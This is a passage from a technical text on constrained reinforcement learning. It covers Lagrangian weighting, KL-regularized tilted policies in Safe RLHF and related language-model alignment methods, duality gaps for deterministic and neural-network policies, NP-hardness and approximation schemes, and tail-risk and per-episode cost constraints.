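V(s) = max over π(·|s) of [ Σ π(a|s)Q(s, a) + τH(π(·|s)) ]

where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

Because γ is below 1, only one function V satisfies these equations. Given V, choosing the action probabilities in a state is a one-step problem with an entropy bonus, so it has one solution. That solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

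This argument treats each state separately because the overall objective is not concave in the policy. The constrained problem still has a zero duality gap, because averaging the visit frequencies of two policies gives a policy whose discounted entropy is at least the average of theirs. Training at λ* therefore recovers the optimal policy for the constrained regularized problem, except in states that policy never visits.

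Ding and colleagues also regularize the multiplier, by adding τλ²/2 to the Lagrangian, and prove that the result has a unique saddle point. The added term pulls the multiplier toward zero, and setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows that the expected cost at the saddle point exceeds d by τλ. In the two-action example, the entropy bonus alone gives p = 0.3, exactly the limit, at the right weight. With the added term, τ = 0.1 gives λ = 5.80 and p = 0.88, nearly three times the limit, while τ = 0.01 gives p = 0.36, so the designer needs a small τ or a stricter threshold.

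### KL penalties and the tilted policy

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. One can treat this as a one-step problem in which the state is a prompt x and the action is a complete response y. To keep the model from drifting too far, the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

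KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence from π_ref to π is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If π_ref is uniform over n responses, the divergence is log n − H(π), so an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty toward a uniform policy.

For one prompt, the objective is:

Σ π(y)(r(y) − λc(y)) − βKL(π‖π_ref)

To find its maximizer, define a new policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential factor:

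π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − λc(y))/β ) / Z_λ

Here Z_λ is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(y) − λc(y) = β log( π_λ(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z_λ

Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves:

β log Z_λ − βKL(π‖π_λ)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π_λ, so the tilted policy π_λ is the only maximizer. Every other policy's objective value is lower by exactly β times its divergence from π_λ.

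The formula implies that λ* depends on the reference policy as well as on the rewards and costs. In the two-action example with β = 1, reaching p = 0.3 requires a weight of 6.85 if the reference policy is uniform and 9.04 if it goes fast 90% of the time.

#### How fast the cost falls

Differentiating log π_λ(y) with respect to λ gives −(c(y) − E[c])/β, where E[c] is the expected cost under π_λ. The expected cost therefore changes at the rate:

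dE[c]/dλ = −Σ π_λ(y)c(y)(c(y) − E[c])/β = −Var(c)/β

Over many prompts, Var(c) is the average of the variances within each prompt. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove the same formula as a statement about the curvature of the dual function in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Since a variance is never negative, the cost still never rises with λ, so a designer can find λ* by bisection.

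Raising the weight λ lowers the cost only on prompts where the reference model's possible responses differ in cost. If the cost is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for harmless ones, raising λ shifts probability from the harmful group to the harmless group but leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, prove a related result for a constraint on how often a model expresses each of several perspectives. The optimal policy changes the total probability of each perspective but keeps the distribution of responses within it. They also describe how a weaker KL penalty amplifies small differences in reward, until all but the highest-scoring responses have probabilities near zero. In experiments, they trained models to favour one side of a disagreement over cultural values. After the same number of training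 steps, models trained with a weaker penalty were harder to steer toward the other side by instruction. Weakening the penalty to get closer to the unregularized optimum can thus remove abilities that neither r nor c measures.

### Adapted and fixed weights in Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied the constrained formulation to language models. Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead.

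Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before training with PPO-Lagrangian and 2.45% harmful after three rounds. The drop was not due to the adapted multiplier alone, because each round also brought new preference data and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

In a separate, more direct test of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 compared the models' responses with those of the starting model. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adapted multiplier.

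The seven fixed weights were widely spaced round numbers, so the adapted run may have done better because it reached a better value, not because it kept adjusting. The result therefore doesn't show that a fixed weight is inherently worse. With a KL penalty and exact optimization, training at a fixed λ* would give the same policy as an adapted multiplier that settles at λ*. In practice, training stops before it reaches the exact maximum, so the path to λ* can also matter.

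### Finding the weight before training

Safe RLHF is expensive. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that it requires training a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, showed that one can at least avoid adjusting the weight during training. From the derivation above, the maximized Lagrangian is:

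D(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_ref[ exp( (r − λc)/β ) ] ] + λd

The outer average is over prompts and the inner one is over responses from the reference model, so evaluating D does not require training a policy. The designer samples several responses to each prompt from the reference model, scores them with the reward and cost models, and replaces the expectations with sample averages. Minimizing the result over λ is a convex problem in one variable, and the designer can reuse the same scores for other thresholds or values of β. The designer then trains the language model once, on r − λ*c.

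For this last step, Huang and colleagues used the combined score to label which of two responses is better, then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a supervised method that targets the same KL-regularized objective. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, requiring its average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin. They used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to compute weights for eight margins, then trained a model at each weight. The predicted safety improvements were close to the measured ones, and the trained models nearly satisfied the constraints. Because the same cost model supplied both the training signal and the measurements, the experiment tests the optimization more than the safety of the responses.

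The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimated weight stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. One reason is that the estimate can shift probability only among sampled responses. If the sample misses a rare safe answer, reaching the same average cost takes a larger weight.

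Huang and colleagues also developed a version for designers who have human preference data but no reward or cost model. It uses the rearranged formula for r − λc to recover scores from trained models. The reward is β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt, where π is a model trained only for helpfulness. The safety score is calculated in the same way from a model trained only for safety. This version performed slightly worse, which they attribute mainly to imperfect training of those two models.

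#### Using the weight without training

Chittepu and colleagues skip training. They estimate λ* from reference samples and use r − λ*c to choose among the frozen model's responses. Their main test used best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. For two 3-billion-parameter models, weights below the estimate led to costs above the limit, while weights above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

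Best-of-N only approximates the tilted policy, because N, rather than β, determines how strongly it favours high scores. When the system uses the score to guide each token (a word or part of a word) during generation, the link to the constrained optimum is weaker still, and Chittepu and colleagues describe the weight as a heuristic.

They also prove a bound on the error in the estimated weight, which shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing a sample size. If scores and costs lie between −1 and 1, β = 1, and the search for λ covers 0 to 2, it would take more than 600 billion responses per prompt to bring the part of the bound that depends on the number of responses below 0.1. The experiments are better evidence that modest samples suffice.

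The results looked less clear when GPT-4o-mini rated the responses. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed whether the weight was zero, the estimated value or much higher. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't properly separate the two qualities, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in the evaluation. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for the chosen trade-off comes from learned scoring models similar to those that set the weight.

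### Shared weights, restricted networks and scoring errors

A single weight for all prompts controls only their average cost. Suppose all prompts are like the two-action example, but the fast action has a gain of 8 on half of them and 4 on the other half. With an entropy coefficient of 1, a weight of about 7.7 gives an average cost of 0.3. The policy then takes the fast action 57% of the time on high-gain prompts and 2% of the time on low-gain prompts. This is optimal for the problem as stated, but someone who mostly sends high-gain prompts faces almost twice the intended risk.

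*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also limits the average, arguing that a separate limit on every response would make training brittle because it would depend on the worst violation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit.

The uniqueness proof also assumes that the policy can have any distribution for each prompt. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so changing its behaviour on one can change its behaviour on others. In the example with two kinds of prompt, suppose the network can't distinguish them and must use the same p for both. The average gain is then 6, and at the precomputed weight of 7.7 the best p is 0.15. The network stays within the limit but uses only half the allowance. The correct weight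 for this network is 6.85, which the designer could not have found from a dual function that assumes unrestricted policies. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) analyses this gap between unrestricted distributions and those that a model's parameters can represent.

For unrestricted policies with a KL penalty, the only maximizer at λ* is both safe and optimal. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues more generally that the Lagrangian approach does not guarantee safety and optimality at the same time. That claim is too strong for this setting, but it does apply when the network cannot represent the maximizer or training stops before reaching it.

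Exact optimization does not remove errors in the reward and cost models. The cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation agreed with humans 70.44% of the time about which of two responses was more harmful, and classified responses as safe or unsafe with 85.83% accuracy. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the shortfall in the regularized objective is at most proportional to the reward model's error, and the constraint violation is at most proportional to the safety model's error. They measure these errors on responses from the reference model, but the tilt shifts probability toward responses with high combined scores, which the reference model may rarely give. A harmful response that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless therefore becomes more likely if its reward is high, and changing λ does not correct the rating.

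## Policies that no weight can reach

So far, the constrained optimum has always been among the policies that maximize the weighted reward at λ*, and the difficulty was picking it out. This depended on the agent being free to randomize, because the proof of a zero duality gap relies on mixing policies. If the designer allows only deterministic policies, or only those that one neural network can represent, some mixtures are unavailable, and the constrained optimum may not maximize the weighted reward at any weight.

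### A third action and no randomizing

Suppose the agent in the two-action example can also take a detour, with reward 6 and cost 0.5, and the threshold is d = 0.5. (The medium action in earlier sections had the same cost but earned 8.) The agent must commit to one action. The fast action exceeds the threshold and the safe action earns 4, so the constrained optimum is the detour, with value 6.

Under the weighted reward, the detour is worth 6 − 0.5λ. It beats the safe action only if λ is below 4, and it beats the fast action, which is worth 10 − λ, only if λ is above 8. No weight does both:

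| Weight λ | Fast | Detour | Safe | Upper bound D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The lowest bound is 7 and the constrained optimum is 6, so the duality gap is 1. At λ = 6 the fast and safe actions tie, but the detour scores lower than both, so no tie-breaking rule would select it.

No weight selects the detour policy, because the reward gained per unit of safety cost rises as the cost increases. Moving from safe to detour adds 2 to the reward and moving from detour to fast adds 4, each for an extra half unit of cost. The weighted sum applies the same weight to both moves. Detour scores higher than safe only if the weight is below 4, but at any weight below 8, fast scores higher than detour.

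An agent that could randomize would earn 7 by going fast in half of all runs and choosing the safe action in the rest. This equals the lowest bound, as it would in any finite discounted CMDP. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so forbidding randomness leaves D(λ) unchanged at every weight. The duality gap for deterministic policies in these CMDPs is therefore exactly the reward lost by forbidding randomness.

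### The upper edge of the convex hull

The next plot shows the safe action (S), the detour (D) and the fast action (F). The x marks the half-and-half mixture of fast and safe:

```
reward
 10 |                   F
  9 |                .
  8 |            .
  7 |         x
  6 |      .  D
  5 |  .
  4 S
    +---------+---------+--- cost
    0        0.5        1
```

Maximizing J_R − λJ_C amounts to lowering a line of slope λ from above until it first touches an attainable point. The line can touch only points on the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the attainable points. The detour lies below that edge, so no weight makes it optimal. If the detour earned a reward of 8, it would be a corner of the hull and would be optimal for every weight between 4 and 8. If it earned 7, it would lie on the edge and tie with the other two actions at λ = 6.

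A designer who sees the cost jump from 1 to 0 as λ passes 6 can't tell whether any useful policy has a cost in between. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the designer would need to know the trade-off curve around the threshold to find out, which means solving the constrained problem first.

However, the possible loss is limited in a finite discounted CMDP with one constraint. Some deterministic maximizer at λ* has a cost C_low of at most d, so by the earlier bound the gap is at most λ*(d − C_low). In the example this is 6 × 0.5 = 3, and the detour recovers 2 of the 3. The difference d − C_low can be tiny when the agent rarely visits any particular state, so unreachable policies matter most when a single decision accounts for much of the cost.

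### The cosine-sine problem

Ramirez and colleagues show the same failure for a continuous choice, in a problem that they adapted from Degrave and Korshunova. They minimize cos x, which is equivalent to the following problem for x between 0 and π/2:

maximize 1 − cos x subject to sin x ≤ d

One can think of x as a speed setting. Both reward and cost rise from 0 to 1 over the interval, so the optimum is the highest setting within the cost limit d, x* = arcsin d. For d = 0.3, x* is about 0.305 and the reward is about 0.046.

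The weighted objective is:

W(x) = 1 − cos x − λ sin x

Its second derivative, cos x + λ sin x, is positive everywhere inside the interval. The curve therefore bends upward throughout, and its highest point is at one of the ends. Since W(0) = 0 and W(π/2) = 1 − λ, there are only three possible outcomes:

- For λ below 1, the maximizer is π/2, which has a cost of 1 and breaks the limit.
- For λ above 1, it is 0, which has no cost and earns nothing.
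- For λ = 1, the two ends tie.

When the trade-off curve is concave, the weight that minimizes D equals the curve's slope at d. Here the slope is d/√(1 − d²), or about 0.31 at d = 0.3, but D is lowest at λ = 1, where D = 0.3. The duality gap is therefore about 0.25.

Using the slope as the weight does not help. At λ = 0.31 the derivative of W is zero at the constrained optimum x*, but W curves upward, so x* gives the lowest value of W on the whole interval. Gradient ascent moves up to π/2 from any starting point above x* and down to 0 from any starting point below it.

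#### Why a damped multiplier works

The usual way of adjusting the multiplier also fails on this problem. Ramirez and colleagues report that x either oscillates around the solution or stops at an end of the interval. At π/2, for example, the cost curve is flat, so raising the multiplier does not push x back down.

A damped update solves the problem. It adds a term that reacts at once to the current excess cost:

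effective weight = λ + κ(sin x − d)

As before, λ accumulates past excess cost. The damping coefficient κ determines how strongly the effective weight responds to current excess cost. If x drifts above x*, the effective weight rises immediately and pushes x back down. If x drifts below x*, the effective weight falls and the reward pushes x back up.

This correction has to outweigh the tendency of x to move away from x*. Differentiating the slope of the weighted objective at x* shows that this requires κ to be greater than (1 − d²)^(−3/2). This lower bound is about 1.15 at d = 0.3 and 4.6 at d = 0.8. Ramirez et al. used κ = 12. Starting from x = 0.5 and λ = 0, their method reached arcsin d to three significant digits within 1,000 updates at every threshold they tested, including 0.1 and 0.8.

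The multiplier λ settled at d/√(1 − d²) each time. A new run with λ fixed at this value would still end up at 0 or π/2. The damped method works because its weight changes with x, which is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. The convergence guarantee is only local. The experiment is weak evidence about large networks because it had one variable and exact gradients.

The recovered solution is also optimal only if the designer must commit to one setting. Choosing π/2 in 30% of runs and 0 in the rest meets the limit on average and earns a mean reward of 0.3, more than six times the reward from x*.

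Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed weight can be justified when the reward is concave and the cost convex in the variables that training adjusts. The earlier robot, with reward √u and cost u, meets this condition. Neural networks rarely do, because training adjusts their parameters, and reward and cost depend on those parameters in complicated ways.

### Neural-network policies

A network that outputs action probabilities can randomize, but it can't represent every stochastic policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss in terms of how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. They describe a class of policies as ε-universal if, for every policy π, some parameters θ satisfy:

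Σₐ |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| ≤ ε in every state s

(With continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.) Small differences can compound, because one different action may put the agent in a different state for the rest of the run. If rewards lie between −B_R and B_R, replacing π with π_θ changes the total reward by at most B_R · e, where:

e = ε/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which the policies can differ, and the other from how long each difference can matter. By the same argument, the total cost changes by at most B_C · e.

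The approximating policy could therefore exceed the limit slightly. To prevent this, take the best unrestricted policy for the tighter limit d − B_C · e and approximate that one instead. Tightening the limit loses at most λ_ε · B_C · e in reward, where λ_ε is the optimal multiplier at the tighter limit. The class therefore contains a policy that respects the original limit and earns at least:

R*(d) − (B_R + λ_ε B_C) · e

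The dual value of the class lies between this number and R*(d), so the duality gap is at most (B_R + λ_ε B_C) · e. If no policy can meet the tighter limit, no finite λ_ε exists and the bound is uninformative.

Paternain and his co-authors state their bound on the dual value with ε/(1 − γ) in place of e. That term is correct for returns multiplied by 1 − γ, which are averages per step, but too small for discounted totals. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a bad action, after which it loses 1 per step forever. If γ = 0.99 and the network can't push the probability of the bad action below 0.005, then ε = 0.01. The agent's expected discounted total is then about 34 instead of 100, a drop of 66, but ε/(1 − γ) is only 1.

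With the corrected factor, ε has to be as small as 0.0001 before the reward part of the bound falls to 1% of the highest possible total when γ = 0.99 and B_R = 1.

#### What the bound leaves out

Many networks are not ε-universal for any small ε. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks generally output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't represent a policy that drives either fast or slowly but never at a speed in between. Adding layers doesn't change this, because the limitation is in the form of the output.

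They also tested a coarse policy class on their grid world with two bridges. They merged neighbouring squares into blocks and made the agent use the same action probabilities throughout each block. The duality gap grew with block size, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

A dual value close to R*(d) does not by itself guarantee that the class contains a good policy. In the three-action example, the dual value for deterministic policies is 7, the same as the stochastic optimum, but the best permitted deterministic policy earns only 6. The argument above rules this out for small ε by constructing a policy within the limit.

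The most important omission is that reinforcement learning usually finds a local optimum, whereas the dual function uses the best policy in the class at each weight. Paternain and his co-authors assume that training always comes within some δ of the best weighted value, and δ appears directly in their error bound. A designer generally can't measure δ without knowing the best value. In the cosine-sine problem with λ = 0.6, gradient ascent from x = 0.5 moves to 0, although the weighted value is 0.4 higher at π/2. Training can therefore end far from the constrained optimum even when the network has almost no duality gap.

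The earlier fix, drawing one of several stored policies before each run, makes the set of attainable points convex again even if each network is small, but it does not address local optima.

### Why deterministic policies are hard to find

Drawing networks at random does not help a designer who needs predictable behaviour or has to explain each decision. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, adds that deterministic policies are easier to implement and help several agents coordinate.

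With one cost limit, the earlier check for a feasible policy also works for deterministic policies, because the lowest cost any policy can achieve is always achieved by a deterministic one. But finding the best deterministic policy within the limit is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The knapsack problem shows the source of the difficulty. A robot passes a row of items and takes or leaves each one. The reward is the item's value, the cost is its weight in kilograms, and the robot can carry at most 10 kg. Suppose one item is worth 9 and weighs 6 kg, and two others are worth 7 and weigh 5 kg each. The best choice is the two lighter items, which are worth 14 together.

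A robot that maximises a weighted sum with weight λ takes every item worth more than λ per kilogram. The heavy item is worth 1.5 per kilogram and the others 1.4, so any λ low enough for the robot to take the lighter items also makes it take the heavy one. The robot therefore takes all three items, which are too heavy together, or only the heavy one, or none. At exactly λ = 1.4, it is indifferent about the lighter items but still takes the heavy one. In general, finding the best combination of items can require comparing an enormous number of combinations.

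*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a problem of this kind is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness in the environment. The problem's constraint limits the running total cost at every step, which is the same as limiting the final total when costs are non-negative and nothing is random.

#### Two limits and the Hamiltonian cycle

With two limits, even finding a deterministic policy that meets them is NP-hard. In the proof sketched earlier, from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the agent moves through a graph with N vertices, and two limits force it to visit every vertex once per loop. They can do so because an agent that collects 1 at the start of every m-step loop earns:

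1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ)

The total falls as m rises, so it determines the length of the loop. With four vertices and γ = 1/2, loops of two, three and four steps give totals of about 1.33, 1.14 and 1.07, and a route that never returns to the start gives 1. The m vertices in a loop are all different, because a memoryless deterministic agent that revisited one before returning to the start would repeat the same actions forever and never get back there.

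One constraint counts each payment as a cost of +1 and caps the total at 1/(1 − γᴺ). The other counts it as −1 and keeps the total from falling below that value. A loop that satisfies both is a Hamiltonian cycle, and deciding whether a graph contains one is NP-complete.

Randomizing removes the difficulty. If the four-vertex graph has a three-step loop and a route that never returns, the agent can follow the loop in 47% of runs and the other route in the rest. Its expected total then equals the required value exactly, even if the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. Linear programming can find such a mixture efficiently.

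### What approximation can achieve

NP-hardness rules out an efficient exact method, but it does not rule out an efficient method that is nearly optimal. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) explains that such a scheme lets the user trade accuracy for running time. It returns a solution that meets the constraints and is worth at least 1 − ε times the optimum. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε.

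McMahan developed such a scheme for deterministic policies with one cost limit, settling a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. His method finds the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a required reward, then picks the highest reward whose lowest cost is within the limit. In the three-action example, the detour earns at least 6 at the lowest cost, 0.5. Earning 7 requires the fast action, at a cost of 1. The highest reward achievable within the limit is therefore 6, so the method chooses the detour, which no weight selects.

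With several steps, the agent carries the demand v along with its state. It chooses an action and assigns a new demand v(s′) to each possible next state, such that:

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′) ≥ v

Minimizing the expected cost over these choices is again an ordinary MDP, in which each state is an original state paired with a demand. There could be a huge number of demands, so the method rounds them down to a grid. Assigning demands to the next states is a knapsack problem, which the method solves approximately by considering one next state at a time and rounding the running total.

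Rounding down makes the demands slightly easier to meet, so it never raises the cost. If any deterministic policy meets the limit, the method returns one that meets it and earns at most ε less than the best such policy. Otherwise it reports that none exists. The returned policy needs some memory because its action depends on the remaining demand as well as the state, but the same history always leads to the same action.

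The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest for large problems. For H steps, S states and A actions, with rewards of size at most r_max, the bound on the running time is proportional to:

H⁷S⁵A · r_max³/ε³

With 100 steps and 1,000 states, H⁷S⁵ alone is 10²⁹. McMahan describes a faster variant, but the method still needs a list of all states and their transition probabilities, as the earlier linear program does.

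#### Several cost limits

No efficient method can guarantee strict compliance with two or more limits, because even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore allows each expected cost to exceed its limit by at most ε. With this slack, the policy it finds achieves at least as much reward as the best deterministic policy that stays within every limit. Here the agent carries a budget for each future cost instead of a demand for reward, and the method rounds the budgets up.

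A designer who can't accept any excess can lower every limit by ε before running the method. The resulting policy respects the original limits and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the lowered limits. This works only if some deterministic policy can meet the lowered limits, or at least if the method still finds one.

The number of constraints appears in the exponent of the running time, so the method is efficient only when that number is small and fixed. McMahan proves that some restriction on the number of constraints is unavoidable. If it grows as a power of the problem's size, finding a policy is NP-hard even when each cost may exceed its limit by ε. For continuous states, he obtains a policy that is within ε on both reward and cost, provided that rewards, costs and transitions change smoothly with the state.

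He also compared the 2025 method on knapsack problems with the standard approximation scheme for knapsacks and a version that learned the budgets by function approximation. All three achieved high values. The standard scheme always respected the weight limit, and the 2025 method almost always did. The learned version was the fastest but exceeded the limit the most, although McMahan thinks it may be the only practical option when there are very many states.

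## Safety requirements that an average cost does not express

The threshold d limits an expected cost, so the results so far apply only to requirements about averages. Let C be the total cost of one episode, so that J_C = E[C]. Suppose a steady policy costs 0.3 in every episode, while a risky policy costs 30 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Both have J_C = 0.3. If they also earn the same reward, J_R − λJ_C is the same for both at every λ, so no weight makes training prefer one to the other. Other measures do distinguish them:

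| Measure | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a cost above 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 0.3 | 6 |
| Highest cost | 0.3 | 30 |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways to write a safety constraint. It gives the identity behind the weighted sum for only one, a limit on expected total cost, and only when cost and reward share a discount factor.

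### The chance of a bad episode

A designer may want to limit how often an episode's cost exceeds a budget b:

P(C > b) ≤ δ

The probability of an event is the expected value of its indicator, a number that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If every episode has a fixed length and there is no discounting, the designer can define a new cost that is 1 at the end of each episode with C > b and 0 otherwise. Its expected total is P(C > b), so the designer can use the weighted sum again, with λ now measuring reward per unit of probability.

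However, the final charge depends on the whole episode, while a cost c(s, a) can depend only on the current state and action. McMahan therefore adds the cost accumulated so far to the state. If the requirement is never to enter an unsafe region, the state only needs to record whether the agent has already entered it, and it doesn't need to record even that if entering the region ends the episode.

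Another way to avoid the memory is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never lower than the chance of at least one unsafe step. Limiting the expected number to δ therefore also limits the chance to δ, but it can be much too strict. A robot that enters the unsafe region in 1% of episodes and stays for 20 steps each time has an expected count of 0.2. It meets a 5% limit on the chance of entering, but its expected count is four times the substitute limit of 0.05.

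### Tail averages

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Writing (x)₊ for the larger of x and 0, it equals:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of [ η + E[(C − η)₊]/α ]

For the risky policy and α = 0.05, the minimum is at η = 0, which gives 0.3/0.05 = 6.

The requirement CVaR_α(C) ≤ b holds if some η satisfies:

E[(C − η)₊] ≤ α(b − η)

For a fixed η this limits an expected value, so the designer can add a weighted penalty at the end of the episode for the excess over η. The designer also has to search for the right η.

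Weighting the tail average itself is less reliable, because the earlier proof of a zero duality gap relied on mixing policies. Suppose one policy always costs 6 and the other is the risky policy. Both have a tail average of 6 at α = 0.05. If a coin flip chooses between them before each episode, the worst 5% of episodes consist of the 0.5% of all episodes that cost 30 and another 4.5% that cost 6, which average 8.4. A mixture can therefore break a limit that each policy meets alone, so the gap may not be zero.

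### Limits on every episode

The strictest requirement on total cost is that every episode stays within the budget:

P(C ≤ b) = 1

Requiring the cost to stay within b with probability 1 is a chance limit with δ = 0, so no policy can satisfy it with slack. In a finite problem, a finite weight on the indicator of a violation is still enough to enforce it. With b = 0.5 in the two-action example, any weight above 6 rules out the fast action. With infinitely many actions, no finite weight may be enough. For example, if the earlier robot earns reward √u and u is now its probability of an accident, no finite weight makes it stand still.

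The agent can also enforce the limit directly by tracking its remaining budget, B. Starting from B₀ = b, the budget changes as follows:

Bₜ₊₁ = (Bₜ − cₜ)/γ

Wachi and colleagues show that, with non-negative costs, an episode stays within its limit b exactly when cₜ ≤ Bₜ at every step, where Bₜ is the remaining budget. The next step's budget is (Bₜ − cₜ)/γ, because later costs count less. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.1 has (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1 left, so it can incur the same cost at every step forever. Besides checking each action, the agent must avoid situations where every available action would exceed the budget, such as being far from a charger with a nearly empty battery.

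If costs can be negative, the final total can be within the limit even though the running total exceeded it earlier. For example, a robot's plan may have an acceptable total because it includes a later recharge, but the robot stops halfway if its battery runs out first. For such cases, McMahan considers "anytime" constraints, which apply the limit to the running total at every step.

### Adding past cost to the state

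Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, explain when the running total is all the memory an agent needs. They call it the stock. For a cost budget b, the stock z starts at −b and changes by the rule:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ + cₜ)/γ

The final excess over the budget is then:

C − b = γᵗ(zₜ + discounted cost from step t onward)

Two histories that lead to the same state and stock therefore have the same possible final excesses, apart from the factor γᵗ. That factor doesn't matter for a measure such as (C − b)₊, because multiplying the excess by a positive number multiplies the measure by the same number. If such a measure also changes smoothly enough, an agent can choose optimally from the state and stock alone. Choosing the starting stock also sets the η needed for a tail average.

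The chance of exceeding the budget b is harder to handle, because its indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at b. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, cite a proof that dynamic programming, which computes optimal values step by step, cannot optimize such indicators in discounted problems where episodes may never end.

They also give an example where adding the stock to the state is not enough. At each step an agent can collect 1 and continue, or stop and collect nothing. What it collects counts as both reward and cost, and the discounted total should be at most 1. If the limit applies to the expected total, the best policy without memory continues with probability 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 53%, so the agent collects nothing in 47% of episodes and exceeds the limit in 28%. An agent that sees its stock can collect once and then stop, which gives a total of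 exactly 1 every time. But both policies have an expected total of 1, so r − λc still gives them the same value. The designer has to change the constraint as well as the state, for example by limiting the expected amount above 1.

Tracking past cost can make the problem much larger. If each of 30 steps may add a different power of two to the total, more than a billion totals are possible. McMahan notes that the problem is NP-hard for every common type of constraint except a limit on an expectation, even if the policy may randomize. His approximation method for a limit on the probability of exceeding a cost budget relaxes both the budget and the permitted probability by ε.

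### Utility-constrained policies

A utility-constrained decision process limits the expected value of a function of the total cost, instead of the expected total itself. Moghimi and Ávila Pires developed a practical training method for such problems. In their experiments the problem is:

maximize J_R subject to E[(C − b)₊] ≤ 0

The excess cost (C − b)₊ is never negative, so constraining its expected value to zero requires essentially every episode to stay within the budget b. For a fixed λ, the policy maximizes the expected value of the total reward minus λ(C − b)₊. This objective is still a weighted sum, but of reward and excess cost.

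An ordinary critic predicts average future cost, which is not enough to calculate an expected excess. Their critic instead predicts the distribution of future cost, and the code combines this distribution with the current stock. Training draws a budget between 0 and 30 for each episode and keeps a separate multiplier for each budget level. The designer can then choose a budget after training without starting again. (The multiplier-augmented policy described earlier receives the multiplier as an input, whereas this one receives the cost so far.)

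They tested five variants on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals, with a budget of 25:

| What the constraint limits | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost when over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, random training budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess, one training budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average, random training budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
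| Average, one training budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average, no stock in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

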